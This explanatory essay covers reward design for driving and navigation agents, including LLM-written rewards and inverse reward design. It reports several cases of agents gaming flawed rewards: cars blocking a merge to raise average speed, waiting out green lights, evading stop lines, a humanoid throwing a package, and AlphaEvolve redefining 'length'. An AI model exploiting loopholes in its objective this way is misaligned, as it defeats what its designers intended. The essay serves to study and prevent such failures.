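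- Arriving takes 250 time steps and earns 250 × 4.9 = 1,225.
- Crashing halfway earns 125 × 4.9 − 11 = 601.5.
- Staying parked costs 500 × 0.1 = 50.

The collision penalty is 10, about the reward the car collects in 0.2 seconds. Even with a penalty of 100, crashing would score more than 500 points higher than staying parked.

Arriving has the highest return, so a car that can arrive safely should do so rather than crash on purpose. The reward favors the wrong option when the car has to choose between a risky move and waiting. One of the seven rewards also came from a racing game, where Knox and colleagues say that real safety standards shouldn't apply.

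### Indifference points

The other two rewards put the crash last, but that leaves open how much risk they favour. The third check measures this by finding the chance of success, p, at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

p × (return for arriving) + (1 − p) × (return for crashing) = return for staying parked

Solving for p gives

p = (parked − crash) / (arrive − crash)

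Suppose a car receives a reward of 1 per kilometre on a 10-kilometre route and loses 50 in a crash, while a parked car receives 0. Completing the route gives 10 and crashing halfway gives 5 − 50 = −45, so driving and parking have equal expected reward when the car completes 45/55, or about 82%, of its trips. At that rate, the car completes 4.5 trips for every crash and drives 45 + 5 = 50 kilometres between crashes. Driving therefore has a higher expected reward than parking if the car crashes less than once every 50 kilometres on average.

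In this example, driving breaks even when the reward the car collects between crashes equals the crash penalty, which happens when the number of kilometres per crash equals the penalty. A designer who sets the penalty to 50 has therefore decided, probably without meaning to, that one crash every 50 kilometres is tolerable.

In 2018, Isele and colleagues trained an agent to cross intersections with a reward of 1 for success, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each 0.2-second step. With a 20-second limit, the total reward is 0.8 for arriving, −10.1 for crashing and −1 for waiting until time runs out. Crossing and waiting therefore have the same expected reward when the probability of success, p, is about 0.83. Because the route is only 20 metres long, Knox and colleagues calculate that this indifference point corresponds to one crash every 110 metres.

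The time limit also affects the indifference point. Isele and colleagues allowed 60 seconds when the view was blocked, which lowers the return for waiting to −3. If the crash penalty and everything else stay the same, the indifference point drops to one crash every 47 metres.

Knox and colleagues compared these figures with estimates for US drivers, including drunk 16- to 17-year-olds, whom they assumed to have 37 times the normal crash risk for their age. Even the most cautious of the nine rewards favoured driving when the car crashed about 2,000 times as often as these teenagers. The figures depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, but the gap is far too large for those assumptions to explain.

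They also suggest reducing the guesswork in choosing weights by expressing every term in money. US transport officials valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. If a kilometre of travel is worth one dollar, the penalty for a fatal crash should equal the reward for driving 11.6 million kilometres. *Tactical Decision Making for Autonomous Trucks by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pathare, Laine and Haghir Chehreghani, 2024) used a reward based on the total cost of operating a truck.

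### The objection from learning

A realistic collision penalty may stop the agent from learning to drive. The comparison with the teenager implies roughly one crash every 2,000 kilometres when drunk, and so about one every 75,000 when sober. Requiring the sober rate in the 10-kilometre example would take a collision penalty of 75,000. An untrained car might crash every half kilometre, so it would gain 1 and lose 150,000 per kilometre. It would quickly learn to stay parked, and would then miss the practice it needs to improve.

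Staying parked is the right choice for a car that drives this badly, but it is still a local optimum if the car could learn to drive safely.

Knox and colleagues reply that the penalty can start low and rise to its true value as the car improves. With a penalty of 0.4, the untrained car loses 0.8 per kilometre in crashes and earns 1, so driving has a positive net reward. Once the car crashes only every 100 kilometres, a penalty of 80 gives the same loss per kilometre. When the penalty reaches its true value, the optimal policies are those of the true reward. They also suggest starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well.

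They did not test the rising penalty. It can fail if it rises faster than the car improves, because driving then yields less reward than parking and the car parks again.

### Standing still and crashing early

Penalties for effort, like penalties for collisions, can keep an agent from moving. Suppose a robot is 10 metres from its goal and can get there in 20 steps. It earns a reward of 1 for each metre of progress and receives a fixed effort penalty for each step it moves. Before it learns to steer, it gets only 0.1 metres closer per step on average.

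| Effort cost per step | Direct trip, 20 steps | Clumsy movement, 20 steps | Standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | +9 | +1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | +4 | −4 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −2 | −10 | 0 |

With a penalty of 0.05, even clumsy movement earns more than standing still, so the robot keeps moving and can learn to steer. At 0.6, standing still earns the highest score, so the reward is misspecified and more training won't help. At 0.3, the reward is right, but the robot may learn to stand still before it learns to steer. Scoring a hand-steered trip, as described earlier, would distinguish the 0.3 case from the 0.6 case.

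Reward terms are harder to balance when the robot shares space with people. In *Imagined Potential Games* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a robot sometimes has to back out of a narrow hallway to let someone pass. Its reward function rewards progress and penalizes effort. Sun and colleagues trained the robot successfully with a partner that reacted to it, but not in the narrow hallway when the partner ignored it. They note that rewarding progress may discourage yielding, and that a robot that has learned to yield takes a long time to learn to reach the goal.

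Per-step penalties can also make an early crash the best outcome, like the fall down the stairwell in the first grid. Suppose penalties for speed, jerky movement and straying from the path add up to 0.5 per step. A 200-step trip accumulates 100 in penalties and earns 10 for reaching the goal, for a total of −90. Driving into a wall after five steps gives a total of −2.5. The designer would need a collision penalty above 87.5 to make the trip score higher than the crash.

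A car stuck behind an obstacle faces the same choice. Under the roundabout reward, waiting ten seconds reduces the reward by 10, as much as a collision does. Abouelazm and colleagues warn that an agent may therefore choose to hit the obstacle.

### Task first, behaviour later

Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, developed a two-stage reward curriculum for robots that learn to stand still or otherwise neglect the task. It sorts the terms into a base reward for the task and an auxiliary reward for how the robot behaves:

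reward = (1 − w) × base + w × auxiliary

The robot starts with w = 0, so it learns only the task. When the base reward has levelled off and is at least 1.5 times what random actions earned, w gradually rises to its target value. The program stores the two rewards separately so it can recalculate the reward of old experience whenever w changes, as hindsight relabelling does when the goal changes. Both methods need an algorithm that can learn from old experience, in this case SAC or TD3.

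One test used a simulated mobile robot in rooms and corridors with fixed and moving obstacles. It had laser range measurements and a planned path that took only the permanent obstacles into account. Its full reward was

goal + (1 − w) × 0.02 × progress + w × 0.5 × (speed + smoothness + path)

Reaching the goal earned 10. The last three terms, each ranging from −1 to 1, rewarded driving near 1.2 metres per second, accelerating gently and staying close to the planned path. Freitag and colleagues chose this range instead of −1 to 0 so that the robot wouldn't learn to crash immediately. A collision ended the episode without a penalty, because they had found that a penalty mainly hindered exploration.

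The curriculum raised the average success rate from 52.4 to 65.8 per cent. These averages cover the two algorithms and three target weights (0.25, 0.5 and 0.75), with three runs for each combination.

The remaining failures may partly come from the reward. At w = 0.5, perfect behaviour earns 0.75 per step, so 14 such steps earn more than reaching the goal. An episode can last 300 steps, so a robot can earn more by delaying its arrival. TD3 without the curriculum did tend towards slightly longer episodes, and it earned a slightly higher average reward than the version with the curriculum, which succeeded at least as often. In an earlier design, the goal reward also shrank as w rose, and ignoring the goal became the better policy.

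The curriculum made a larger difference for robot arms. At a target weight of 0.25, it raised success in four tasks from 62.1 to 97.6 per cent. At 0.75, success fell to nearly zero with or without the curriculum. Learning the task first can get a robot past a local optimum, but it can't correct a reward that favours the wrong behaviour. The behaviour terms in these tasks were all penalties on movement, so at 0.75 standing still may have been the best policy.

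The exact timing of the switch mattered little as long as the first stage was long enough. Switching after 250,000 steps worked worse than switching later, but better than using the full reward from the beginning.

Curricula of this kind don't always help. Pathare and colleagues added reward terms in three stages when training their truck, but Freitag and colleagues report that this was largely ineffective. The evidence for the two-stage version comes entirely from simulation, with three runs per setting.

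### Limits instead of weights

Constrained reinforcement learning replaces some of the weights with limits. The designer asks for the highest task return for which, say, collisions stay below one per 100 trips. A common way to train such an agent is to subtract λ × collisions from its reward and adjust λ as it learns:

λ ← max [ 0, λ + η × (measured collision rate − limit) ]

η sets how fast λ changes. If η is 10 and the agent crashes on 21 trips out of 100, λ rises by 10 × (0.21 − 0.01) = 2. λ keeps rising until the agent meets the limit, and falls if the agent is safer than the limit requires. If there are several limits, each has its own λ. Methods that adjust λ this way are called Lagrangian methods.

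In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021) argue that constrained reinforcement learning could save much of the work of designing rewards in general, although researchers had used it almost only for safety. They tested it on control tasks relevant to characters in video games.

With a limit on crashes, the designer writes down the acceptable rate directly, instead of setting a penalty of 50 and finding out later that it means one crash every 50 kilometres. However, checking a strict limit takes a lot of driving. At one crash every 75,000 kilometres, the designer would have to simulate 750,000 kilometres to record about ten crashes.

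An agent trained with limits may still learn to stand still, since a parked car never breaks a limit on collisions or speed. If λ rises faster than the agent learns to drive, the agent has the same reason to park as before. A designer can guard against this by also requiring a minimum success rate.

Some goals have no natural limit. Freitag and colleagues prefer to trade energy use and smoothness off against the task, because designers want a robot to use as little energy and move as smoothly as possible, not just to stay below some threshold. Limits seem better suited to collisions and traffic laws.

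Another option is to rank the goals, so that comfort matters only when choosing between equally safe actions. Abouelazm and colleagues note that a strict ranking can't handle two goals of equal importance, and that the version they reviewed still needed a hand-set threshold for each goal. They suggest rulebooks, which can leave some rules unranked relative to each other.

### More capable agents, worse traffic

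In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested the earlier warning that a stronger learner can do more harm with a flawed reward. They trained agents of different sizes on nine flawed rewards, four of them for traffic.

In the best-known case, cars from a side road had to merge onto a highway. The agent controlled some of the cars, and models of human drivers controlled the rest. The true objective was to keep the average travel time short and acceleration low, but the training reward used average speed instead of travel time. Agents with small networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the side road. The highway traffic then flowed freely, and the average speed went up even though some cars were not moving.

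For example, suppose 20 cars are on a highway, one is waiting to join, and each has a kilometre to go. If it merges, all 21 travel at 18 metres per second and take about 56 seconds. If it waits, the other 20 travel at 20 metres per second, which raises the average speed to about 19 even though one car is standing still. Those 20 cars take only 50 seconds each, but if the last car waits for 300 seconds, the average time is 62 seconds before its own drive is counted.

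Stopping was always an optimum of the misspecified reward, but the smaller networks didn't find it. The behavior changed suddenly as the networks grew, so a designer who had tested only small ones would have had little warning. Giving the agent finer control of its cars similarly lowered the true reward, while the training reward stayed about the same.

The true reward fell in only five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly. In one case where it did not fall, agents with larger networks played a video game better by both measures. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, but every detector they list did poorly on at least one task.

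### What more training has done since

More computing power can also make an agent worse by leaving it in a local optimum. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) trained cars in CARLA with a popular reward that adds terms for speed, position and direction. They measured driving score, the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each infraction. When PPO used 1,024 samples per update instead of 256, the score fell from 34 to 2. On many routes the car hardly drove, yet it still earned the rewards for position and direction and lost only some of the reward for speed. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that larger batches reduce the randomness that might otherwise help the policy escape the local optimum.

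The same reward had a loophole at traffic lights. A car waiting at a red light earned the full speed reward, because its correct speed was zero. Some cars learned to wait through the short green phase for the next red. In most training runs, the cars eventually stopped doing this, but the trained cars still slowed down when they approached a green light.

Jaeger and colleagues replaced the sum with a simpler reward:

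(percentage of the route completed in this step) × (penalty factors) − (final penalty)

The penalty factors are between 0 and 1. If speeding has a factor of 0.5, a car that speeds gets half the reward for its progress. Collisions and running red lights end the episode and subtract 1 from the reward. The reward for the route is at most 100 in total, so waiting earns nothing. With this reward, the larger batch raised the score from 21 to 38. In a further experiment, increasing the number of samples from 10 million to 300 million and using even larger batches raised it from 31 to 64.

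This reward would nevertheless fail the parked-car check, because crashing halfway earns about 49 and staying parked earns nothing. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately keep the crash penalty small so that it doesn't discourage an untrained car from driving. The best policy is still to finish without a crash, but the reward gives a car that can't do so reliably little incentive to stay parked. The driving score has the same weakness, since a parked car scores zero.

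Extensive training doesn't close loopholes in individual reward terms either. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained cars on a map of Tartu, Estonia, for the equivalent of 57 years of driving. The reward penalised crossing a stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the intersection, so some cars drove around it in the oncoming lane. This manoeuvre accounted for about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations that Sisask and colleagues inspected in the CARLA simulator. Most of the others occurred because CARLA and the training environment had different rules for when a car has run a red light.

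The reward had no term for stopping at stop signs, because the map didn't distinguish them from yield signs. The cars still learned from the collision penalty to stop when other traffic was coming, which is much of the purpose of a stop sign. Of the 117 stop-sign violations, 62 per cent happened when there was no one to yield to, but 14 per cent created a dangerous situation.

Sisask and colleagues gave each car random reward weights during training and let it see most of them, so one policy learned to drive in many styles. The designer can choose the weights after training. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) does this with ten weights, and *CounterPlay* (2026) gets cautious, normal and aggressive driving from one policy by changing only the weights for style.

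Giving a policy its reward weights as inputs can make it worse at the task. In *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026), a policy given three reward weights had a goal score of 94.70 per cent, compared with 99.29 per cent for an ordinary policy.

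## Crowd navigation with rewards written by language models

In crowd navigation, a robot must cross a space full of walking people. Designers judge it by how often it arrives, how often it hits someone, how long it takes and how much it disturbs the people around it. As in driving, the reward has to balance these aims, and several research groups now let a language model write the reward function.

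Liu, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Intention Aware Robot Crowd Navigation with Attention-Based Interaction Graph*, built a simulator and a hand-written reward that later studies use as a starting point. Their system is known as CrowdNav++. The robot moves at up to 1 metre per second in a square 12 metres wide, with up to 20 people, and detects anyone within 5 metres. It gets 10 for reaching the goal and −20 for a collision. On every other step it gets

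2 × (reduction in straight-line distance to the goal) − (intrusion penalty)

A separate model predicts where each person will be over the next five steps. If the robot is in a spot where someone is predicted to be k steps from now, the penalty is 20/2ᵏ, which is 10 for one step ahead and 0.625 for five. When several penalties apply, the robot receives only the largest.

Because progress rewards telescope, a robot loses no reward by going around a crowd, apart from the effects of discounting and the time limit, while cutting through it can bring a large penalty. A designer who wants faster trips has to penalize time or lower the penalty for cutting through, and either change makes the robot take more risks around people.

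In *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling*, Soualhi, Saraydaryan and Matignon (2026) found that their robots kept farther from people when personal space was given more weight. With too much weight, the robots reached the goal less often because they avoided gaps they could have used.

The reward in CrowdNav++ also had a loophole. If people step aside for the robot, it can earn a high reward by forcing everyone to yield. Liu and colleagues prevented this by changing the simulator instead of the reward, so that simulated people avoid one another but don't react to the robot.

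### Searching for the weights

Designers can automate trial and error by putting a second loop around the training. The inner loop trains a policy on a given reward R. The outer loop tries different rewards and looks for the one that maximises

F(A(R))

Here A(R) is the policy that the learning algorithm produces from R, and F is the task metric.

*Learning Navigation Behaviors End-to-End with AutoRL* (Chiang, Faust and colleagues, 2018) did this for a wheeled robot with a laser scanner. A person chose six reward terms, and the outer loop set their weights. The first 100 agents got random weights, and an optimiser then proposed new weights based on how often earlier agents reached the goal. After finding the best reward, the program kept it fixed and tuned the sizes of the neural networks.

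The outer loop found weights that a person would be unlikely to choose. The robot received 16.1 for arriving and lost 0.446 on every step, but the penalty for a collision was only 0.12, about a quarter of the penalty for one step. The robot probably learned to avoid obstacles mainly from another term, which added 0.671 per step for each metre between the robot and the nearest obstacle. The outer loop scored only the trained behaviour, so it did not favour weights that make sense to a reader.

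In the training building, the tuned agent scored 0.90 on the task metric, compared with 0.54 for a hand-tuned one. In three new buildings the gap was much smaller, with the tuned agent succeeding 89 per cent of the time and the hand-tuned one 86.5 per cent. The tests there allowed more time, which probably helped the hand-tuned agent because it tended to twirl and take long paths.

### Rewards written as code

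AutoRL can only adjust terms that a person has supplied. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *EUREKA*, had the language model GPT-4 write the whole reward function as a Python program. The model receives a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward. The search then works like this:

1. The model writes 16 reward functions.
2. PPO trains a policy on each one that runs without errors.
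3. The program picks the reward whose policy scores best on the task metric.
4. The model receives that reward, along with a record of how each of its terms and the task metric changed during training.
5. It writes 16 new versions, and the process repeats for five rounds.

The training record helps the language model find which part of a reward isn't working. In one example, an early version added the distance between a robot hand's nearest fingertip and an object to the reward, so the hand got more reward for staying farther away. The revised version used exp(−10 × distance), which is highest when the fingertip touches the object. Without the training record, the average score on one set of tasks fell by 28.6 per cent.

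Eureka's rewards beat those written by human experts on 83 per cent of 29 simulated robot tasks. Earlier work had tuned the PPO settings for the human rewards, which makes the result more impressive. But Eureka selected its rewards with the same metric that Ma and colleagues used for the final comparison.

Much of the computation goes into training a policy for every candidate reward. *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduces CARD, a system designed to reduce this training. CARD trains on the first reward and keeps the recorded runs. Before training on a revised reward, it checks whether the successful runs usually earn more per step under that reward than the failed ones. If they don't, the language model revises the reward again. CARD matched or beat Eureka on 12 robot-arm tasks while processing about 14,000 tokens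 per task, compared with Eureka's 663,000.

The check can miss a loop like the bicycle's. Suppose a successful run takes 10 steps and earns 2 per step, while a robot that circles for 100 steps earns 1 per step. The reward passes because the successful run has the higher average, but the agent maximises the total, which is 20 for succeeding and 100 for circling. Sun and colleagues use averages because a failed run can collect more reward just by lasting longer, yet an agent could exploit this during training.

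### How EvoNav searches

*EvoNav* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to crowds, using the CrowdNav++ network and simulated people who again ignore the robot. The language model gpt-oss-120B receives a description of the task, the metrics, a simple seed reward and general advice, such as to reward progress and penalise getting too close to people. It writes eight reward functions, which then go through three stages.

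The first stage needs no training. Zhao and colleagues recorded 100 scenes with ten different robot paths in each. A fixed rule ranks the ten paths, putting success first, then progress, then collisions. Each candidate reward ranks the same paths by the reward they have collected so far, and its score is the average Spearman correlation between the two rankings. For ten paths, this is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / 990

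A reward that swaps the top two paths scores 0.988, and one that swaps the best and the worst scores only 0.02.

The model uses these scores to write the next generation of rewards. In a mutation, it makes a small change to a good reward to fix a particular weakness. In a crossover, it combines two rewards, for example the safety terms of one with the efficiency terms of the other. It also writes some new rewards from scratch to keep the candidates varied. This continues for ten generations, each taking a few minutes on an ordinary processor.

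In the second stage, each candidate reward is used to train a small policy for 8,000 steps. The language model receives the policy's success rate, travel time, path length, intrusions and distance from people, then revises the reward code. After 16 rounds, the rewards move to the third stage, which trains full policies for 10 million steps each. The language model revises the rewards over three rounds, then ranks them.

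The seed reward shows why a search needs to be able to recover from a bad start. Zhao and colleagues describe it as a simplified version of the CrowdNav++ reward, but the printed code measures the wrong distances. On an ordinary step it pays

2 × (distance from the start before the step − length of the step)

A robot that stopped 8 metres from its starting point would earn 16 per step, more than the 10 for reaching the goal. This may just be a misprint.

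### Local optima among reward functions

The outer loop can also get stuck in a local optimum, so Eureka restarts its search five times. *RF-Agent* (2026) arranges its candidate rewards in a tree and mutates them in two ways, either by prompting the model for a reward with a different form or by adjusting only the weights.

*R^2E* (October 2026) gives the language model three roles, called Explorer, Guardian and Evolver, so that the search combines bold and cautious changes. It outperformed the methods it was compared with on simulated robot tasks, especially on the harder ones involving hands.

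### More arrivals and more intrusions

Zhao and colleagues compared four rewards using the same network and training procedure. The table shows results from tests in which people vary in size and speed and sometimes change direction. The last column gives the share of time the robot spends in places where people are about to be.

| Reward | Success | Collisions | Timeouts | Path length | Intrusion |
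|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written (CrowdNav++) | 89.35% | 7.88% | 2.77% | 21.31 m | 4.18% |
| Eureka | 86.71% | 10.03% | 3.26% | 20.87 m | 7.26% |
| CARD | 91.35% | 6.12% | 2.53% | 20.83 m | 7.20% |
| EvoNav | 93.22% | 4.47% | 2.31% | 20.38 m | 7.71% |

EvoNav's reward cut collisions by more than 40 per cent compared with the hand-written one, but the robot intruded on people almost twice as much. In a more predictable crowd, success rose from 94.0 to 95.6 per cent while intrusion nearly tripled, from 3.06 to 8.89 per cent. Zhao and colleagues illustrate their results with a scene in which the hand-written reward leads to intrusions and EvoNav's does not, although EvoNav's led to more intrusion on average.

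This pattern is consistent with how the search works. The first-stage rule covers success, progress and collisions but not comfort. The later stages measure intrusions, but how much these count depends on the language model rather than on fixed weights.

A robot can reach its goal more often without disturbing people more. Soualhi and colleagues hand-wrote a reward for reducing the robot's overlap with the personal space of people nearby. In one of their tests, the success rate rose from 83 to 87 per cent, while the share of time spent within 45 centimetres of someone fell from 11.1 to 6.6 per cent. Paths became about 7 per cent longer. Their crowds had 15 people, so these figures aren't directly comparable with EvoNav's.

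The size of EvoNav's advantage is also uncertain. In a separate comparison of language models, Zhao and colleagues report success rates of 84.3 per cent for the hand-written reward and 91.2 per cent for EvoNav with the same model as before. Both figures are lower than in the main test, so the conditions must have differed. With the weakest of the five models, EvoNav reached 86.2 per cent.

### What the evolved rewards look like

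Zhao and colleagues found three patterns in the evolved rewards. The first is a penalty that grows as the robot gets closer to a person. For example, a penalty of 2 × exp(−2 × distance) is 1.1 at 0.3 metres, 0.27 at 1 metre and almost zero at 3 metres. It gives the robot a signal at every distance, unlike a penalty that applies only within a fixed distance.

The second pattern makes progress more valuable near the goal, so the robot can take detours early on and head straight for the goal at the end. Depending on how the code calculates this, it could bring back the bicycle's loophole. Suppose a metre of progress is worth 1 when the robot is 3 metres from the goal and 2 when it is 2 metres away. If the code uses the distance after each move, approaching from 3 to 2 metres earns 2 and retreating loses 1, so the robot gains 1 on each round trip. If it uses the distance before each move, the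 robot loses 1 on each round trip.

Potential-based shaping would rule out such loops, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that the model-written rewards it studies don't generally take that form. EvoNav's robots timed out in only about 2 per cent of episodes, so they evidently weren't looping often.

The third pattern is a penalty for straying from the most direct path, which probably explains the shorter trips. It may also contribute to the intrusions, since the direct path often leads through the crowd.

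### Choosing the metric instead of the reward

Automatic reward search still needs a person to define the success metric. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) points out that this can move the effort from writing the reward to writing the metric, which may be just as hard. If the metric has a loophole, the search can favor rewards that exploit it, just as an agent can exploit a flawed reward.

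*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) gives an example from outside robotics involving AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to evolve programs. A user describes how AlphaEvolve raised its score by creating a new type of list and redefining "length". A second model checked each experiment for common loopholes beforehand, but new ones often appeared during the search.

*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) shows the same problem with a simulated humanoid. The instruction was to walk up to a package, stand behind it, keep contact and push it to a target. Trained with Eureka's reward, the robot threw the package to the target instead. The throw counted as a success, and Eureka receives only numerical feedback, so it could not detect the error.

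The Reward Design Agent uses a model that takes video as input. It splits the instruction into subtasks, trains a policy on each candidate reward, and scores how well the recorded behaviour accomplishes each subtask. It then explains what went wrong and revises the reward.

At one point, the humanoid was pushing the package with its torso. The agent detected this and multiplied the reward for moving the package by the lower of the two hands' contact scores. If the hands score 0.8 and 0.1, the robot gets only a tenth of the reward for pushing. The robot had been completing the task since early in the search, but its score for following the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68 over several rounds, compared with 0.28 for Eureka.

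Across four humanoid tasks, the Reward Design Agent scored 0.70 for following instructions, compared with 0.47 for Eureka, but Eureka had a slightly higher success rate. On 12 simpler robot-arm tasks, the gap was small. A language model also gave these final scores, so it may miss some of the same flaws as the model that guided the search.

Ma and colleagues also tried human feedback. A person described what was wrong with a running humanoid's gait, and the model revised the reward accordingly. Most of the 20 people who compared videos preferred the new runner to Eureka's original, even though the new one was slower. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) searches for a racing reward without a numerical task metric. It discards rewards that rank recorded drives badly and then trains on the rest.

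### Rewards that fit one simulator or learner

A search picks the reward that works best with a particular learning algorithm and simulator, so it can easily overfit in Booth and colleagues' sense. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a reward's success depends on the algorithm, and give this as a reason for showing the language model how training went, which helps it write a reward that suits that algorithm.

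Soualhi and colleagues found that the effect of a reward term in crowd navigation depended strongly on the network. They added a penalty for approaching people at high relative speed and tested it in a corridor. The success rate rose from 60 to 77 per cent with one network but fell from 72 to 59 per cent with another. Each figure is an average of three training runs.

In the Hungry Thirsty grid, rankings of rewards under different algorithms hardly agreed. This is a concern for EvoNav's second stage, which trains with A2C for 8,000 steps to choose rewards that will be used to train with PPO for 10 million. Zhao and colleagues defend the short runs by showing that scores have a similar distribution in each stage, but this doesn't show that the same rewards do well in both. A better argument is that the second stage raised the success rate after full training from 90.1 to 92.9 per cent.

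Results also depend on the simulator. EvoNav's crowds move in an open square, where a penalty for leaving the direct path does little harm. In a building, the same penalty could keep a robot stuck in a dead end. When Liu and colleagues tested their CrowdNav++ policy on a real robot in a small room with up to four people, it succeeded in 15 of 18 trials. In the other three, the robot hit a wall, and there had been no walls in training. They also acknowledge that their simulated people are far from realistic and that real people do react to robots.

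AutoRL shows that a reward found by search can still produce behaviour that transfers from simulation to the real world. Its path-following robot, trained only in simulation, travelled about 240 metres through an office building in three runs without a collision.

### What the search costs

The table shows how many policies each method trains for one task, using the settings from the experiments above.

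| Method | Policies trained |
|---|---|
| AutoRL | 1,000 |
| Eureka | up to 400, including five restarts |
| Reward Design Agent | 20 or 40 |
| EvoNav | 24 full and 128 short |
| CARD | up to 3 |

AutoRL took 12 days. Chiang and colleagues consider this worthwhile for navigation because the resulting policies are better and work in new buildings without retraining. A small search can also miss good rewards. When the Reward Design Agent generated eight candidates per round instead of one, success on two test tasks rose from 20 to 100 per cent. Lee and colleagues suggest having the model check its own rewards for flaws before training, to avoid wasting runs.

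Zhao and colleagues report that EvoNav took 9.2 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 36 hours for CARD. The EvoNav figure is hard to reconcile with the 24 full training runs in its third stage. Soualhi and colleagues needed about two hours for a run of the same length in the CrowdNav simulator, and at that speed the third stage alone would take 48 hours. The 9.2 hours may exclude part of that stage or reflect a much faster set-up.

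The third stage also added little, raising success from 92.9 to 93.2 per cent, with fewer collisions but more timeouts. A designer with a small budget could reasonably stop after the second stage.

Extra rounds of revision can make a reward worse. CARD's third revision helped on two difficult tasks but considerably lowered performance on two others, perhaps because the model kept changing a reward that already worked. *R^2E* lists deciding when to stop revising as an open problem, along with remembering failed rewards so that later rounds don't repeat them.

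## Lavaland: inferring the reward instead of trusting it

Designers can check a reward only on the maps they have, and many of the experts who wrote rewards for Hungry Thirsty produced ones that worked only in some layouts. This is partly why Booth and colleagues advise treating a written reward only as evidence of what the designer wants. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues had already worked out how a robot could do this by considering which maps the designer had in mind.

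Lavaland is an example grid world in which a designer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. Her training maps have no lava, so she doesn't think to penalise it. Later the robot gets a map where lava lies on the shortest route. If it optimises the reward as written, it drives through the lava. No test on Alice's own maps could have revealed this misspecified optimum.

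### The written reward as evidence

The reward for a route is w·φ, where φ counts the cells of each terrain and w gives each terrain a weight. Alice writes the weights w̃, which may differ from the true weights w*. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume she is more likely to write a reward if it leads to truly good behaviour on the training map:

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp( β w*·φ̃ )

Here φ̃ is the average terrain count of the routes the robot takes on the training map under w̃, and β says how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that some weights w are the true ones:

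P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp( β w·φ̃ ) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability before seeing Alice's reward. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every reward she could have written.

Suppose the training map has two routes, one of six dirt cells and one of four grass cells. Alice writes a reward of −1 for every cell and an extra −1 for grass, so the robot takes the dirt route. To keep Z(w) short, assume she could have written only one other reward, which would have sent the robot over the grass. Let β be 1.

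The robot first estimates whether grass is worse than dirt. If the true reward for grass is −2 per cell, the dirt route is worth −6 and the grass route −8, so the probability that Alice writes the reward she did is e⁻⁶/(e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁸), or 0.88. If the true reward for grass is −1 per cell, the routes are worth −6 and −4, and the probability is 0.12. Starting from even odds, the robot now assigns a probability of 0.88 to grass being worse.

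Now suppose an unknown red terrain is either lava, with a reward of −20 per cell, or gold, with a reward of +18 per cell. Neither training route crosses red terrain, so the routes are worth −6 and −8 under both hypotheses. Both give a chance of 0.88, and the odds between them stay even. The −1 that Alice's reward literally gives a red cell is therefore no evidence about the true reward there.

She may not even have been able to express a view on them. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) points out that the set of possible true rewards need not match the set a designer can write.

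### Planning for the worst case

On the new map, the robot can take a direct route with four dirt cells and one red cell, or a detour with nine dirt cells.

| Route | As written | If red is lava | If red is gold | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −5 | −24 | +14 | −5 | −24 |
| Detour | −9 | −9 | −9 | −9 | −9 |

A robot that maximises the average still takes the direct route, because averaging throws away the uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a set of candidate weights from the posterior and choose the route with the best worst case:

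best route = argmax over routes of [ min over candidates w of w·φ(route) ]

The detour wins, with −9 against −24.

Adding 100 to both routes under the lava hypothesis doesn't change which route that hypothesis favours, but it changes the rule's choice. The direct route would then score 76 or 14 and the detour 91 or −9, so the rule would send the robot into the red cell. The candidates therefore need a common reference point. If they all give the starting state the same value, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. In preliminary tests, the average terrain count from the training map worked best as the reference.

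The robot can also take the worst case separately at each step instead of once for the whole route, which was considerably more reliable. A limited sample of candidate reward functions will probably include one that penalizes lava, but it may not include one that gives the worst case for every terrain at once.

### Results and over-caution

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested four versions of Lavaland and measured how often the robot entered lava, which covered 5 per cent of the test maps. In the first version, the robot can recognise lava, but Alice's training map has none. In the second, two sensors give matching readings for every terrain in training, but one classifies lava as grass and the other classifies it as the target. Alice's reward could have relied on either sensor, so the cautious robot goes to the target that both sensors classify as the target. It reliably avoided the lava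 in both versions.

The other two versions are more realistic because the lava is not labeled. Each cell produces 50 noisy measurements. Alice's reward is either a linear formula fitted to 1,000 samples of familiar terrain, or a set of weights on a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and target. With the formula, the cautious robot again largely stayed out of the lava. The classifier made the task much harder for every method, since it is fairly likely to misclassify at least one lava cell as the target.

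The drawback is that the robot also avoids good surprises. In the table it gives up +14 if the red cell is gold, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that it would steer clear of "a giant pot of gold". If unknown terrain blocks every route, the robot may never arrive. The researchers expect that robots will need to ask the designer further questions.

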